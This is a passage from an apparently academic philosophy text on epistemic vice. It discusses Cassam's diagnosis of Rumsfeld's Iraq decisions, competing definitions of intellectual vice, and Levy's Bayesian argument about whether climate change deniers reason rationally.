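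Even here, bias may not have changed the analysts' conclusion. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* reviews a book by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thinks the analysts' reading of Saddam's behaviour was wrong but "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". If he is right, unbiased analysts might have reached the same conclusion with less certainty.

Cassam grants that biases presumably influenced Rumsfeld, but says that no bias explains his treatment of Shinseki better than arrogance does. That may be true, though arrogance is a less convincing explanation of the disagreement over how many troops were needed. Shinseki had served in the Balkans, where the peacekeeping force was large, while Wolfowitz had just watched a very small force apparently succeed in Afghanistan. If people generally give too much weight to their own recent experience, the same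 bias would have pushed the two men towards opposite estimates, and neither estimate would tell us much about their characters.

### What would settle the weights?

Cassam is willing to combine these explanations, but this leaves open how much weight each deserves. In *Socio-structural explanations can support, rather than undermine, vice epistemology*, Masakayan (2025) notes that the details of how to combine them are still unclear, and proposes examining each context closely to determine the "ratio" between character traits and social factors.

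Looking closely is good advice, but there may be no ratio between the contributions of the different causes. Suppose that a humble secretary with a proper occupation plan has a 10 per cent chance of sending far too few troops. Either arrogance or the lack of a plan alone raises this to 30 per cent, and the two together raise it to 90 per cent. Arrogance then adds 20 points if there is a plan and 60 if there isn't. Together the two factors add 80 points, but 40 of these arise only when both are present, so any way of dividing those 40 between them would be arbitrary.

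The best evidence of how much Rumsfeld's character mattered in his actual circumstances is how other people acted in similar ones. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a retired general, told Rumsfeld and Franks in front of the president that he was not sure they had enough troops, so the circumstances did not force everyone to the same view. But Franks claims in his memoir that the light, fast plan was his own, and that he rejected proposals for both larger and smaller forces. That counts against giving Rumsfeld's character much weight, although Franks had some motive to claim credit for the plan, since the invasion succeeded.

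It would also help to know how Rumsfeld behaved on other subjects, and here there is independent evidence of a kind that Oliver's case lacks. John Batiste, a general who turned down the command of American forces in Iraq, called him contemptuous, dismissive and arrogant, and said that "he doesn't listen". Rumsfeld also named Shinseki's successor fourteen months before Shinseki retired, and well before the public dispute over troop numbers. Cassam reads this as disdain.

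Still, Rumsfeld had been arguing with much of the army since 2001 over his plans for smaller and faster forces. He may have expected its leaders to ask for more troops whatever the facts were. That would have been a reason to discount their advice somewhat, though not to ignore it.

Some of the evidence is ambiguous. In an account reprinted in the Congressional Record (2004), Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, says that anyone who offered to tell Rumsfeld what postwar Iraq would look like would have been out of his office before the next sentence. Feith meant this as praise for Rumsfeld's respect for uncertainty, but it also describes a man who did not listen to forecasts. To tell whether he was respecting uncertainty or just not listening, we would need to know whether he was as impatient with optimistic forecasts as with pessimistic ones.

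### Nine labels for one failure

Ricks and Cassam use at least nine labels between them for the failings of Rumsfeld and his colleagues, but several rest on the same evidence, so readers can mistake the number of labels for the number of findings. Cassam cites Rumsfeld's intolerance of dissent as evidence of both closed-mindedness and dogmatism, and the low troop figure as evidence of both overconfidence and wishful thinking.

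Arrogance, wishful thinking and closed-mindedness are worth distinguishing because they lead to different behaviour. If Rumsfeld was arrogant towards generals, he would have dismissed even their good news, which a wishful thinker would have welcomed. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski connects closed-mindedness with a need for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity, and if Feith is right, Rumsfeld was almost the opposite.

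Cassam's three kinds of vice also need different amounts of evidence. To show that Rumsfeld thought wishfully about troop numbers, we need to know only how he reached one conclusion. To show that he had an arrogant attitude towards generals, we need evidence of how he treated them, and to call him an arrogant man, we need evidence from much more of his life. Cassam says both that Rumsfeld's "arrogant attitude" was his undoing and that his conduct expressed his character. A critic could easily prove the claim about his attitude and assume that this also proves the claim about his character.

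Cassam sees no decisive reason to exclude cognitive biases from the epistemic vices. Everyone has biases and people are seldom aware of them, but the same is true of wishful thinking, which he counts as a vice. He accepts that biases would not be vices if nobody could control them, but thinks people can probably learn to reduce them, and that intelligence analysts deserve criticism because they knew about the danger. He says we should be "relaxed" about admitting further kinds of failing that meet his definition. Tanesini (2020), in *Vices of the Mind, by Quassim Cassam*, notes that the last chapter of Cassam's book adds implicit biases, which he treats as attitudes. Matthews (2026), in *Knowing How to be Vicious*, wants the field to consider know-how as well as knowledge of facts.

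Counting confirmation bias as a vice would cause a problem for the argument about Rumsfeld, which presented the bias as an alternative to vice. Evidence of bias would then support a vice explanation, and vice explanations would succeed more often only because they rule out less.

### Is dogmatism a kind of closed-mindedness?

In *Vice Ontology*, Cassam (2017) complains that philosophers have no agreed list of epistemic vices and that their lists are "a hotchpotch". He was replying to Kidd, who had suggested bringing some order to them with the old idea of a capital vice, a vice that gives rise to others. Kidd proposed closed-mindedness as a capital vice that gives rise to dogmatism.

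The suggestion relies on Heather Battaly's definitions. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* describes closed-mindedness as, roughly, an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. Dogmatism is the narrower unwillingness to engage seriously with alternatives to a belief one already holds. All dogmatists are therefore closed-minded, but someone who hasn't made up his mind can be closed-minded without being dogmatic.

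Cassam doubts that closed-mindedness can be separated so neatly from holding a prior belief. In Battaly's example, a person with no prior view on whether there was a Native American genocide investigates the question but ignores all the evidence that there was. Cassam thinks that anyone who inquires like this already believes, at some level, that there wasn't. He may be right about this example, but others are harder to explain this way. A new official with no idea how many troops Iraq will need might consult two friends and refuse to see anyone in uniform. The official may already believe that officers are useless, but he isn't protecting a belief about the number of troops, because he doesn't have one.

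Philosophers also disagree about what counts as dogmatism. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood restrict it to doctrines, meaning general beliefs that support many others. In their view, a mother who refuses to believe overwhelming evidence of her son's crime may be stubborn but is not dogmatic. Battaly's definition has no such restriction, so Rumsfeld could be dogmatic about a troop number. Roberts and Wood could call him dogmatic only if the number stood for a more general belief, such as his faith in small, fast armies.

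Cassam thinks there is not much for the two sides to be right or wrong about. He borrows a distinction from John Locke. Gold has a nature of its own, so our idea of it can be mistaken. By contrast, people formed the idea of courage by combining several features, and any act with those features is courageous. If vices are like courage, philosophers who separate dogmatism from closed-mindedness are drawing a boundary rather than discovering one. Little besides ordinary usage can favour one boundary over another.

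This does not stop vices from explaining things, just as heavy smoking causes cancer even though people decide how many cigarettes make a heavy smoker. But it does weaken the comparison between diagnosing a vice and diagnosing measles. A doctor can infer a good deal from a diagnosis of measles because every case has the same underlying cause, and Cassam doubts that vices in general have anything similar. Foolishness, for instance, seems to have no single motive. Anyone who calls Rumsfeld dogmatic therefore has to say which dispositions they mean.

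Tanesini is more hopeful of finding some order. She welcomes the variety in Cassam's account and agrees that calling wishful thinking a character trait would be strained, but she argues that attitudes are the basic building blocks of epistemic vices. In her view, arrogant people ignore contrary evidence because they hold favourable attitudes towards themselves that protect their egos. (Whether such motives also make arrogance a vice is a separate dispute.) Her proposal has the advantage that psychologists can test it, for example by seeing whether exercises that make people feel more secure also make them less defensive.

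There is still a good case for tolerating a mixed list of vices. Kidd (2021), in *A Case for an Historical Vice Epistemology*, points out that some concepts of vice are everyday, some esoteric and some transient, so one list is unlikely to suit every period. Doctors classify diseases by organ, cause or effect, depending on their purpose. Treating every intellectual failing as the same kind of thing would also hide practical differences. An independent review of the troop numbers might have been enough to correct Rumsfeld if wishful thinking about one question led him astray, but if he despised his generals, he would probably have ignored the review too.

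## Galileo and his careless brother: what makes a trait a vice?

In 1987, the philosopher James Montmarquet published a thought experiment that challenges the natural idea that a trait is a vice because it leads to false beliefs. On that idea, if Rumsfeld was arrogant, his arrogance was a vice because it led him to false beliefs, such as the one about troop numbers. Montmarquet imagines that an evil demon has secretly arranged our world so that people best reach the truth by having the traits we call intellectual vices. He thinks we would not conclude that these traits had been virtues all along.

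In Cassam's story, Galileo is careful and thorough, while his brother Schmalileo is closed-minded, lazy and negligent. The demon ensures that when Schmalileo meets strong evidence against one of his beliefs, the belief is usually true anyway. Suppose both brothers believe that the water in their well is safe. A chemist reports that it contains arsenic, but the demon has tampered with the test. Galileo reads the report carefully and changes his mind. Schmalileo glances at it and keeps his belief. The water is safe, so Schmalileo is right and Galileo is wrong.

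Driver's definition, which ties vice to false belief, seems to make Galileo's care a vice, since in the demon's world care systematically leads to error and carelessness doesn't. That would be absurd. Driver might accept it, though, because, as Dolin explains, she thinks kindness would be a vice in a world where it mostly did harm. The result would be easier to accept if the demon's world were a remote one, but Montmarquet puts the demon in ours. On Driver's definition, then, we would have to rule him out before we could criticise anybody for carelessness.

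### From truth to knowledge

Cassam answers that inquiry aims at knowledge, which requires more than true belief. Schmalileo ignored strong evidence that the water wasn't safe, so he has no justification for believing that it is. He therefore doesn't know that it is safe, and his carelessness is to blame. Galileo doesn't know either, because his belief is false. But Cassam says that Galileo fails despite his care, because the demon impedes him.

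This shows that carelessness doesn't give Schmalileo knowledge, but it doesn't show that care would serve him any better. If he became careful, he would swap a true belief without good grounds for a false one with good grounds, and he still wouldn't know whether the water was safe. Galileo's care also contributes to his failure, because the demon works through it. If Galileo had not read the report properly, he would have been right.

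Cassam (2019) holds that justification requires a reliable method as well as a rational basis. This makes the problem worse, because Galileo's methods are unreliable in the demon's world, so the beliefs he forms with them there are not justified.

| In the demon's world | True belief? | Reliable method? | Rational basis? | Knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | No | No | Yes | No |
| Schmalileo | Yes | Yes | No | No |

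Schmalileo now meets two of the three conditions, and Galileo meets only one. Cassam could say that a method is reliable if it works in normal conditions, just as a reliable car doesn't have to start under water. But if the demon has always run our world, his interference is one of the normal conditions.

Madison, in *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?*, argues that Montmarquet's objection also survives the best-known reply to it. Zagzebski had replied that we count traits such as open-mindedness as virtues only because we think they lead to truth or knowledge, and that we would stop if we found out they didn't. Madison grants this, but points out that what we would then believe about the traits could be wrong. If someone misled us into thinking that open-minded people are usually mistaken, we might stop regarding open-mindedness as a virtue even though it still was one. Madison also imagines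 a woman who has been open-minded and intellectually courageous all her life. If we learn as she is dying that these traits gave her systematically false beliefs, it doesn't follow that she led a life of intellectual vice.

Madison argues against people who define virtue by truth, but the argument also applies to knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so a demon who deprives careful people of the truth also deprives them of knowledge. If a vice is whatever systematically obstructs knowledge, the dying woman's open-mindedness looks like a vice. Cassam can still deny that it is one, because his definition also requires a vice to merit criticism, and she has done nothing to merit any. But then obstructing knowledge does not explain the difference between her and Schmalileo.

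A definition meant for people like Rumsfeld may not need to cover demons, but some real places resemble the demon's world. Where a government controls the press and falsifies statistics, someone who studies the news and the figures diligently may hold more false beliefs than a neighbour who doesn't bother. Cassam can deal with this case because he asks what a trait does as a rule in the actual world, and diligence usually helps people to know things. Such deception would be a problem for his definition only if it were everywhere.

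### The test Cassam gave up

Cassam had a better answer to the demon in his 2016 article, where he defined intellectual vices as character traits that impede "effective and responsible inquiry", a phrase he took from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. Effective inquiry tends to produce knowledge. A responsible inquirer follows the evidence and takes due care. Schmalileo disregards the evidence he has, so he is irresponsible whatever the demon does to the results.

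By *Vice Ontology* (2017), Cassam had replaced this test with the one about gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. Dolin suggests that Cassam found it hard to explain responsible inquiry except as the kind that intellectually virtuous people carry out, which would make the definition circular. Cassam had considered this worry in 2016 and replied that we can describe responsible inquiry without referring to virtuous people, for example by its attention to evidence. This reply only partly works. Saying that carelessness is a vice because it impedes careful inquiry explains little about why care matters.

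The newer test covers more cases than the older one. *The Anatomy of Vice* describes a witness who sees a crime but is so prejudiced that she misidentifies the culprit. Her prejudice keeps her from knowing what she would otherwise have learned by sight, even though she is not conducting an inquiry. The chapter also describes experts whose arrogance and dogmatism put people off listening. Their own inquiries may go well, but they fail to share what they know. The later definition also covers attitudes and ways of thinking, while the 2016 article dealt mainly with character traits.

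Some other obstacles to knowledge don't count as vices because a vice must merit criticism. Stupidity is a vice if it means foolishness, but not if it means low intelligence. Forgetfulness isn't a vice, because we can't reasonably criticise people for it unless it is a sign of something else, such as carelessness. Cassam adds that forgetting may not even be an obstacle to knowledge overall, since it makes room for new knowledge.

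The newer test also fails to cover people who inquire irresponsibly but lose no knowledge by it, perhaps because the answer was never within reach. Under the old test, their irresponsibility counts against them.

### A journalist who expects lies

Real people can also seem to benefit from their vices. The journalist Louis Heren suggested that when a politician tells you something in confidence, you should first ask, "Why is this lying bastard lying to me?" This attitude looks like a prejudice, but it presumably made Heren harder to fool and so more likely to know what politicians intended.

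Cassam replies that it depends on why Heren was suspicious. If he had learned from experience that politicians lie, he was applying a rule of thumb backed by good evidence, which is not prejudice. Someone who follows the same rule out of mere dislike is prejudiced, but doesn't know that a politician is lying even when that is true. Such a person will also refuse to believe politicians who tell the truth.

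Suppose ministers tell a prejudiced reporter 100 things in confidence, and 60 of them are lies. If she takes them all to be lies, she is right about 60 and wrong about 40. Her prejudice produces mostly true beliefs, so on this evidence it would not be a vice by Driver's test. Cassam's test gives the more sensible result that it is a vice. If dislike is her only ground for the 60 true beliefs, none of them is knowledge, and she has missed 40 truths that a better judge of ministers might have learned.

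A prejudice that protects knowledge someone already has is harder for Cassam to explain. Suppose a reporter learns from a leaked budget that a hospital will close, and the minister then assures her that it will stay open. A more trusting colleague, who has read the same document, begins to doubt it and no longer knows that the hospital will close. The reporter ignores the minister because she dislikes him, and her true belief still rests on the document. She surely still knows that the hospital will close, and her prejudice helped her keep that knowledge. Cassam can treat this as one of the lucky exceptions his definition allows.

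### Can anything count against the definition?

Cassam offers his treatment of Heren as a general strategy. When someone describes a vice that seems to help with inquiry, he can reply that the result isn't knowledge, or that the trait isn't really the vice in question. Since the newer definition concerns what vices do systematically, he can also reply that the case is an exception. With these three replies, he might seem able to explain away any counterexample.

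We often have an independent way to tell when each reply applies, and in those cases the complaint is unfair. For instance, we could find out whether Heren had evidence about politicians by looking at how often they had lied to him. The reply about knowledge may be circular, though. Cassam writes that thinking of Schmalileo's belief as the product of negligence implies that it is unjustified. If that is our only reason to call it unjustified, we are saying that carelessness is a vice because it prevents knowledge, and that it prevents knowledge because beliefs that come from vices are unjustified.

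Cassam can break the circle by pointing to the chemist's report that Schmalileo ignored. But then our complaint is that Schmalileo handles evidence badly, and his lack of knowledge is only a consequence. We could make that complaint without mentioning knowledge, which brings us close to Swank's early definition of vice in terms of unreasonableness.

Dolin has a good counterexample to the definition. Some people are epistemically self-indulgent: they want knowledge to excess, or want too much to know the wrong things. A man might spend every evening on football statistics and celebrity gossip and pay no attention to his health or his marriage. He uses good sources and draws sensible conclusions, so he gains a great deal of knowledge. He gains it because of his self-indulgence, not by a fluke, yet we could fairly criticise him for that trait.

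Dolin suggests that Cassam could require a vice to obstruct valuable knowledge, but Cassam would then have to say what makes knowledge valuable. Pointing out that the man's hobby keeps him from learning about his health won't help, because all learning takes time from other learning. A doctor who studies tumours all evening, for example, is not learning about Roman law.

Dolin's other examples of harmless vices are less convincing. He describes people who fume when they have to wait for information, although their anger doesn't affect when they get it. Cassam can answer this easily, because he defines a vice by what it usually does. Impatience often makes people abandon hard questions, so it is still a vice when it does no harm, just as a reckless driver is still reckless on an empty road. Dolin also describes people who don't wonder about things they can never know, such as the contents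 of all the books they will never read. This doesn't seem to deprive them of any knowledge, but it is doubtful that they have a vice. A historian who works hard on the documents she has, and never thinks about the ones that burned, hardly deserves criticism.

Dolin also argues that a trait can obstruct knowledge without being a vice. He imagines people who grew up under domineering know-it-alls and are determined not to be like them. They aim at humility but overdo it, so they are slow to form beliefs and quick to give them up. He also imagines people who grew up having to believe what they were told and now insist on thinking for themselves, but haven't learned how to gather or weigh evidence. Both traits systematically obstruct knowledge. In Dolin's view, these people need gentle guidance and do not deserve criticism, at least until they start to resist the guidance.

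Cassam can agree that these people have no vice, since they merit no criticism. Dolin thinks this gets the explanation backwards. We criticise people for a vice because it is bad, so whatever makes it bad should explain why they merit criticism. If the overly humble lose as much knowledge as the arrogant but merit no criticism, obstructing knowledge can't fully explain why the arrogant do. The demon case suggested the same, and Dolin seems right about this even if one judges the overly humble more harshly than he does.

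### Knowledge from copying

The discussion so far has been about how a trait affects the knowledge of the person who has it. In *Knowledge From Vice*, Levy and Alfano argue that dispositions closer to vices than to virtues reliably help groups acquire knowledge.

They discuss the Tukanoans of South America, who relied heavily on cassava, a highly toxic plant. The Tukanoans scraped, grated and washed the roots, boiled the liquid, and left the fibre and starch to sit for two days before baking them. One person would find it very hard to discover why all this is necessary, because cyanide poisoning from cassava affects only some people, and only after they have relied on it for a long time. A curious cook who skipped the two-day wait and felt fine might well conclude that it was pointless. Cassava reached West Africa in the seventeenth century without the method for detoxifying it, and chronic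 cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some areas.

A group in this position does better if most people copy their elders without asking why. Suppose inquisitive cooks have a 10 per cent chance in each generation of permanently dropping an essential step, and faithful imitators have a 1 per cent chance. After ten generations, the full method has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving among the inquisitive cooks (0.9 to the power of 10) and about a 90 per cent chance among the imitators. But somebody had to invent the method, and Levy and Alfano accept that more reflective teaching may help people improve on what they inherit.

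They do not conclude that blind copying is an intellectual virtue, because the virtues that interest them are competences for which people deserve credit, and people who copy without understanding deserve little credit for what the group has worked out. The example of the cooks separates good effects from virtue, much as Montmarquet's demon does.

Cassam could reply that these people don't have the vice. A girl who copies a grandmother with decades of experience is not gullible, since she has good reason to trust her. This reply is plausible for the girl, but less so for someone who would have copied any elder, competent or not. Blind copying also preserves mistakes. Doctors went on bleeding their patients for centuries partly because their teachers had. So whether copying helps a group know things depends heavily on what the group already believes.

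The example also shows that Cassam's definition is ambiguous. *The Anatomy of Vice* holds that epistemic vices harm their possessors as knowers, but it also counts traits that obstruct the sharing of knowledge as vices. If a trait makes someone bad at inquiry but excellent at passing on knowledge, it is unclear from the definition which effect matters more.

### Do vicious people want the truth?

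Motivational accounts avoid many of these problems because they define a vice by its motivation rather than its results. Zagzebski traces intellectual vices to a "defect of motivation", and Jason Baehr to a lack of desire for knowledge, or too little concern for it. Tanesini's account is also motivational, since she holds that arrogance serves to protect the ego. Battaly has written that vices require bad motives, such as wanting to believe whatever is easiest. But according to Dolin, she is a pluralist who thinks that either bad motives or bad effects can be enough to make a trait a vice.

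The demon can make Schmalileo's beliefs true, but that doesn't make him care about the truth. The lover of trivia wants the wrong things too much, and the overly humble want to be good thinkers, so a motivational account also fits Dolin's verdicts on them.

Cassam's main objection is that many vices don't seem to involve a bad motive. Closed-minded people may want firm answers instead of confusion, which isn't obviously wrong. *Vice Ontology* adds that dogmatism can have different motives. One person clings to a political doctrine because he dislikes uncertainty, and another because it is part of "their sense of who they are".

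Crerar (2017), in *Motivational approaches to intellectual vice*, develops the objection by distinguishing two versions of the motivational account. On one version, a vice requires a bad motive, such as a desire for comfortable beliefs. Crerar's counterexample is Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel, who spends much of the book in bed and can't decide what to think about first. Oblomov is extremely lazy intellectually, but he is merely indifferent and has no desire to be ignorant.

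The other version requires only that a good motive be missing, which accounts for Oblomov. Against this version, Crerar describes people who have vices even though they want the truth. One is the historical Galileo, who is used in this debate as an example of both virtue and vice. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe him as so convinced of his own superiority that he disregarded scientists who disagreed with him and whose work could have improved his. The other is an invented politician called Dave, who went to the best schools and thinks that only people with a similar education are worth listening to. When he considers a policy that will hurt a marginalised group, he ignores what its members say about the harm and relies on his advisers, who play it down. Dave sincerely wants to know what the policy will do, but he listens to the wrong people because he thinks they are the ones who know.

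A defender of motives might say that Dave doesn't want the truth *enough*. We could test this by showing him that his advisers have often been wrong about the poor. If he brushes this aside, perhaps he cares more about his picture of himself than about the policy. But he might also take it seriously and still misjudge what it means, just as a gambler who badly wants to win can misjudge the odds. One such person is enough to make Crerar's case. If Dave has never had reason to doubt his advisers, though, he looks more like someone with an honest false belief about whom to trust, and it is less clear that he has a vice. Crerar answers that Dave should have known better, given his abilities and opportunities.

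Another possible defence is that Dave's immediate motives are bad, since he wants to listen to one group and not another. Crerar replies that motivational theorists can't easily say this. They think open-mindedness is a virtue because it comes from a deeper desire for truth, and they would not praise someone who listened to everybody just to impress colleagues. If virtue depends on this deeper desire, vice should too, and Dave has the desire.

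Crerar concludes that a virtue needs a good motive, while a vice may need no particular motive at all. We don't praise people for giving to charity by accident, but we may blame someone who carelessly walks off with a collection box without noticing what it is. Madison doubts that even a virtue needs a good motive. He compares two people who are equally open to correction and give due weight to contrary evidence, only one of whom is trying to reach the truth. It seems wrong to him to call open-mindedness a virtue in one of them and not in the other.

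In his doctoral thesis, *Bad Judgement*, Crerar (2018) offers an alternative to defining vices by motives or by effects. He holds that intellectual vice takes two forms, motivation towards bad epistemic ends and an entrenched pattern of bad judgement. Dave and the historical Galileo fit the second description, since both persistently misjudge who is worth hearing. Schmalileo fits it too, provided that "bad" means bad in light of the evidence. If it meant "likely to lead to error", the demon could make his judgement good. Oblomov probably fits as well, if he stays in bed because he judges that nothing is worth the effort.

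This handles the cases better than either rival, though it is less unified. Someone who wants comfortable beliefs and someone who is sincerely bad at choosing advisers have different problems, so the account should explain why both count as vices. Crerar answers that each makes a person a bad intellectual agent. That is plausible, but it relies mostly on the notion of bad judgement. It also gives only uncertain support to the charge against Oliver, since Crerar suspects that he may simply lack the talent to recognise reliable sources, in which case his gullibility would not be a vice.

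### What this means for false beliefs

None of these accounts lets us infer a vice from a false belief alone. Driver comes closest, but she judges a trait by the beliefs it produces on a large scale, and one error is very weak evidence of that. Someone with true beliefs can also have a vice, as Schmalileo does.

Madison gives an example similar to that of the woman whose brother gave her the wrong time for the last bus. Alys is learning Welsh, and her mischievous teacher tells her that no communities outside Wales speak it natively, except perhaps a few on the English border. Her belief in this is reasonable but false, because there is a Welsh-speaking settlement in Patagonia.

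Suppose that Alys later meets a man who says he grew up speaking Welsh in Patagonia, and she laughs at him. We might now reasonably wonder about her character, but what we should look for depends on the account. Cassam would ask whether she often dismisses people in ways that deprive her of knowledge. A motivational theorist would ask why she laughed, since she might be protecting her pride or might sincerely have taken him for a friend of her teacher's. Crerar could count either a bad motive or a settled habit of misjudging whom to believe against her. Her false belief about Patagonia is not enough to answer any of these questions.

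## Climate change denial: can a persistent false belief be rational?

Alys was wrong about Patagonia because she trusted her teacher, and nobody would call her irrational for it. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) argues that most people who deny human-caused climate change are in much the same position. But Alys had heard nothing to the contrary, whereas anyone who follows the news has heard many times that climate scientists reject the denial. If Levy is right that the deniers are still rational, the reasoning from false belief to blame fails at its second step, before the question of character arises.

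Levy began his book as an account of how human irrationality produces bad beliefs, but changed his mind during the Covid-19 lockdowns. A belief is bad in his sense if it conflicts with expert opinion and widely available evidence, whether or not the believer has reasoned badly. A detective might decide out of prejudice that a suspect is guilty, when a forensic report she hasn't read shows that he is. She has reasoned badly, but her belief fits the total evidence. Levy thinks that people who deny climate change, by contrast, have usually reasoned well, although their belief conflicts with the total evidence.

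### Believing what other people believe

The argument begins with how little people find out alone. Most of us believe that germs cause disease but could say very little about what a germ is. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. In 1985, a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over the Antarctic, and other scientists doubted it, partly because data from a NASA satellite showed no such change. The satellite had recorded the low readings, but its software had removed them as probable errors. Many scientists who used the data didn't know this. They were relying on someone else's judgement about which readings to believe, and they could hardly have worked otherwise.

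If we have to rely on others, we need some way of choosing them, and Levy holds that this choice also depends on evidence. He calls it higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people have responded to it. When a friend recommends a restaurant, you learn that her evidence favours it, even though you haven't tasted the food. In *Response to Commentators*, a reply to a symposium on the book, Levy admits that he uses the term more broadly than usual. Philosophers mostly use it for evidence that you have handled your other evidence badly, as when you and a friend add up the same bill and get different totals.

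People settle many questions by asking what people like them and people they admire believe, and what everyone around them seems to agree on. Some philosophers object that whether a belief is socially approved has nothing to do with whether it is true. Levy replies that you have some reason to accept a claim if people you have reason to trust accept it. He adds that it makes sense to give more weight to people who share your values, because they are less likely to want to exploit you.

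On this view, people who accept climate science and people who reject it get their beliefs in the same way. An American liberal trusts scientists and universities. A conservative hears from Republican leaders, and from apparent experts on Fox News, that there is little to worry about. In a 2017 survey that Levy cites, 58 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents said colleges and universities had a negative effect on the country, compared with 19 per cent on the Democratic side. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost his seat after endorsing climate science, attributes his change of mind partly to visiting American bases in the Antarctic, where scientists showed him the evidence. Levy suspects that living alongside the scientists and coming to trust them also helped.

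Some of the influences he lists are harder to defend as evidence. It may be reasonable to take some comfort from neighbours who aren't worried, but he also cites studies in which belief in climate change rose during hot spells and fell during cold ones, even among people who knew the difference between weather and climate. A cold week is such weak evidence about the climate that anyone whose belief shifts noticeably because of it is probably making a mistake.

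### Why not look into it?

A denier could surely investigate. Cassam, as Levy reads him, thinks we should respond seriously to dubious claims and consult experts where we lack the technical knowledge. If we dismiss a challenge without engaging with it, we are being dogmatic and lose the right to be confident that it is wrong.

Levy tests this advice on Rex Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science, has published in reputable journals, and argues that carbon dioxide has no effect on global warming. Levy has followed climate science for more than a decade, but he could barely understand Fleming's summary of the argument, let alone find the mistake in it. He estimates that refuting it would take him hundreds of hours of study. Most climate scientists don't work on how radiation passes through the atmosphere, so they would leave the refutation to colleagues who do. Levy concludes that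 he and most climate scientists should move on without trying to refute the argument. A layperson who insists on judging it is more likely to lose knowledge than to gain any.

Judging experts is easier than judging their arguments, but Levy thinks it is still too much to expect. Cassam's example is the Holocaust denier David Irving, whose deceptions the historian Richard Evans exposed. Neither Levy nor Cassam can check the historical record, so Levy suspects that they believe Evans largely because they know other historians agree with him.

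Judging experts is especially hard when people fake the signs of expertise, a practice Levy calls epistemic pollution. Climate change deniers set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of those from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The publisher Elsevier produced promotional material for drug companies that looked like peer-reviewed journals. People who discover such fakes have reason to trust real journals less too.

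Propagandists can even mislead people without telling them anything false. Good studies sometimes point the wrong way by chance. Suppose 90 of 100 sound studies support the truth and ten don't. Someone who hears about all ten misleading studies and only five of the others will get the wrong idea, although every study was genuine. Levy cites modelling by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which propagandists use this method to persuade policymakers of a falsehood while the scientists converge on the truth.

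He compares people in this situation to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist office. The tourist read the map correctly, and the fault lies in the map. Similarly, he thinks climate change denial is false and extremely harmful, but the people who fall for it are not irrational.

But the tourist has only one map, while most people who deny climate change have seen two and know that mapmakers overwhelmingly recommend the one the deniers rejected. The Fleming example doesn't explain this choice. It shows that a layperson who can't follow the physics can't refute a sophisticated dissenter, but that isn't yet a reason to side with the dissenter against nearly everyone else in the field. To defend the denier, Levy has to explain how setting the consensus aside can be reasonable.

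### Two people hear the same scientists

Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, shows how this could happen. As with the strange coincidence about 9/11, we multiply the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Ana and Ben each think there is a 50 per cent chance that human activity is warming the climate. Both learn that climate scientists overwhelmingly say it is. Ana thinks the scientists would be nine times as likely to agree on this if it were true as if it were false, so she moves to 90 per cent. Ben thinks they would say it either way, because their grants depend on it, so he stays at 50 per cent. Then friends he trusts tell him that climate change is a hoax. He thinks they would be four times as likely to say this if the scientists were wrong as if they were right, so he falls to 20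 per cent.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds that the claim is true | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| The consensus multiplies the odds by | 9 | 1 |
| New odds | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| The friends' denial multiplies the odds by | (she hasn't heard it) | 1/4 |
| Final odds | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |

Both have updated correctly. If Ana met Ben's friends and trusted them as much as he does, her confidence would fall only to 69 per cent (odds of 9 to 4). She and Ben would then have heard exactly the same people, and their remaining disagreement would come entirely from their different opinions of scientists. So two people can hear the same testimony, reason correctly from what they already believe, and still disagree widely.

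People who disagree may not come to agree when they get more evidence of the same kind. Levy gives the example of Michael Behe, a defender of "intelligent design", whose own university department posted a statement disowning his theory. We would expect such a statement if the theory was bad, but also if scientists unite against dissenters. Anyone who thinks the statement is equally likely in both cases can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

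The calculation does not show that Ben was right to use the numbers 1 and 1/4, because Bayes's rule only specifies how to get from those numbers to a conclusion. Someone who is convinced for no good reason that his dentist is a spy can still update perfectly on everything the dentist says.

Ben's ratio of 1 is a strong claim that ordinary suspicion of scientists would not justify. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that climate science is rigged, so that scientists would agree whatever the facts were. If it is honest, he thinks the chance of a consensus is 90 per cent if the claim is true and 10 per cent if it is false. Overall, the chance of a consensus is then 93 per cent if the claim is true (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) and 37 per cent if it is false (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). The consensus is about two and a half times likelier if the claim is true, so Ben should rise to about 72 per cent,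 and his friends should then bring him down only to about 39 per cent. He can stay close to 50 per cent after hearing the scientists only if he was already about 90 per cent sure that the science was rigged. We would then want to know what had made him so sure.

The same numbers also give Levy some support. The consensus should raise Ben's suspicion that the science is rigged from 30 per cent to about 46, because, by his estimates, rigged science would always produce a consensus and honest science would do so only half the time. He can therefore come to distrust the scientists more because they agree, without making any error.

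Ben should assess his friends' testimony the same way he assessed the scientists'. If his friends work in the oil industry and would call climate change a hoax whether or not it was, their denial should barely change his confidence. They may also not be independent of each other. Suppose he got the figure of four by counting two friends, each of whom he took to be twice as likely to deny the claim if it was false than if it was true. If the second was only repeating the first, Ben's confidence should have fallen to 33 per cent instead of 20. Levy thinks that people who merely repeat what they hear are very rare, because almost everyone checks it for plausibility. But friends who share a distrust of scientists will find the same things plausible, so their checks may add little evidence.

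Levy says such trust might be reasonable because an ordinary conservative who dismisses climate change has good reason to think that the peers, news sources and politicians she relies on hear from genuine experts. Some do hear from experts such as Judith Curry, a climate scientist with well-regarded publications who promotes doubts about the consensus. But the conservative can know that her side has some experts without thinking that it has most of them. If she accepts that about 97 per cent of climate scientists disagree with her, she needs a reason to trust the other 3 per cent.

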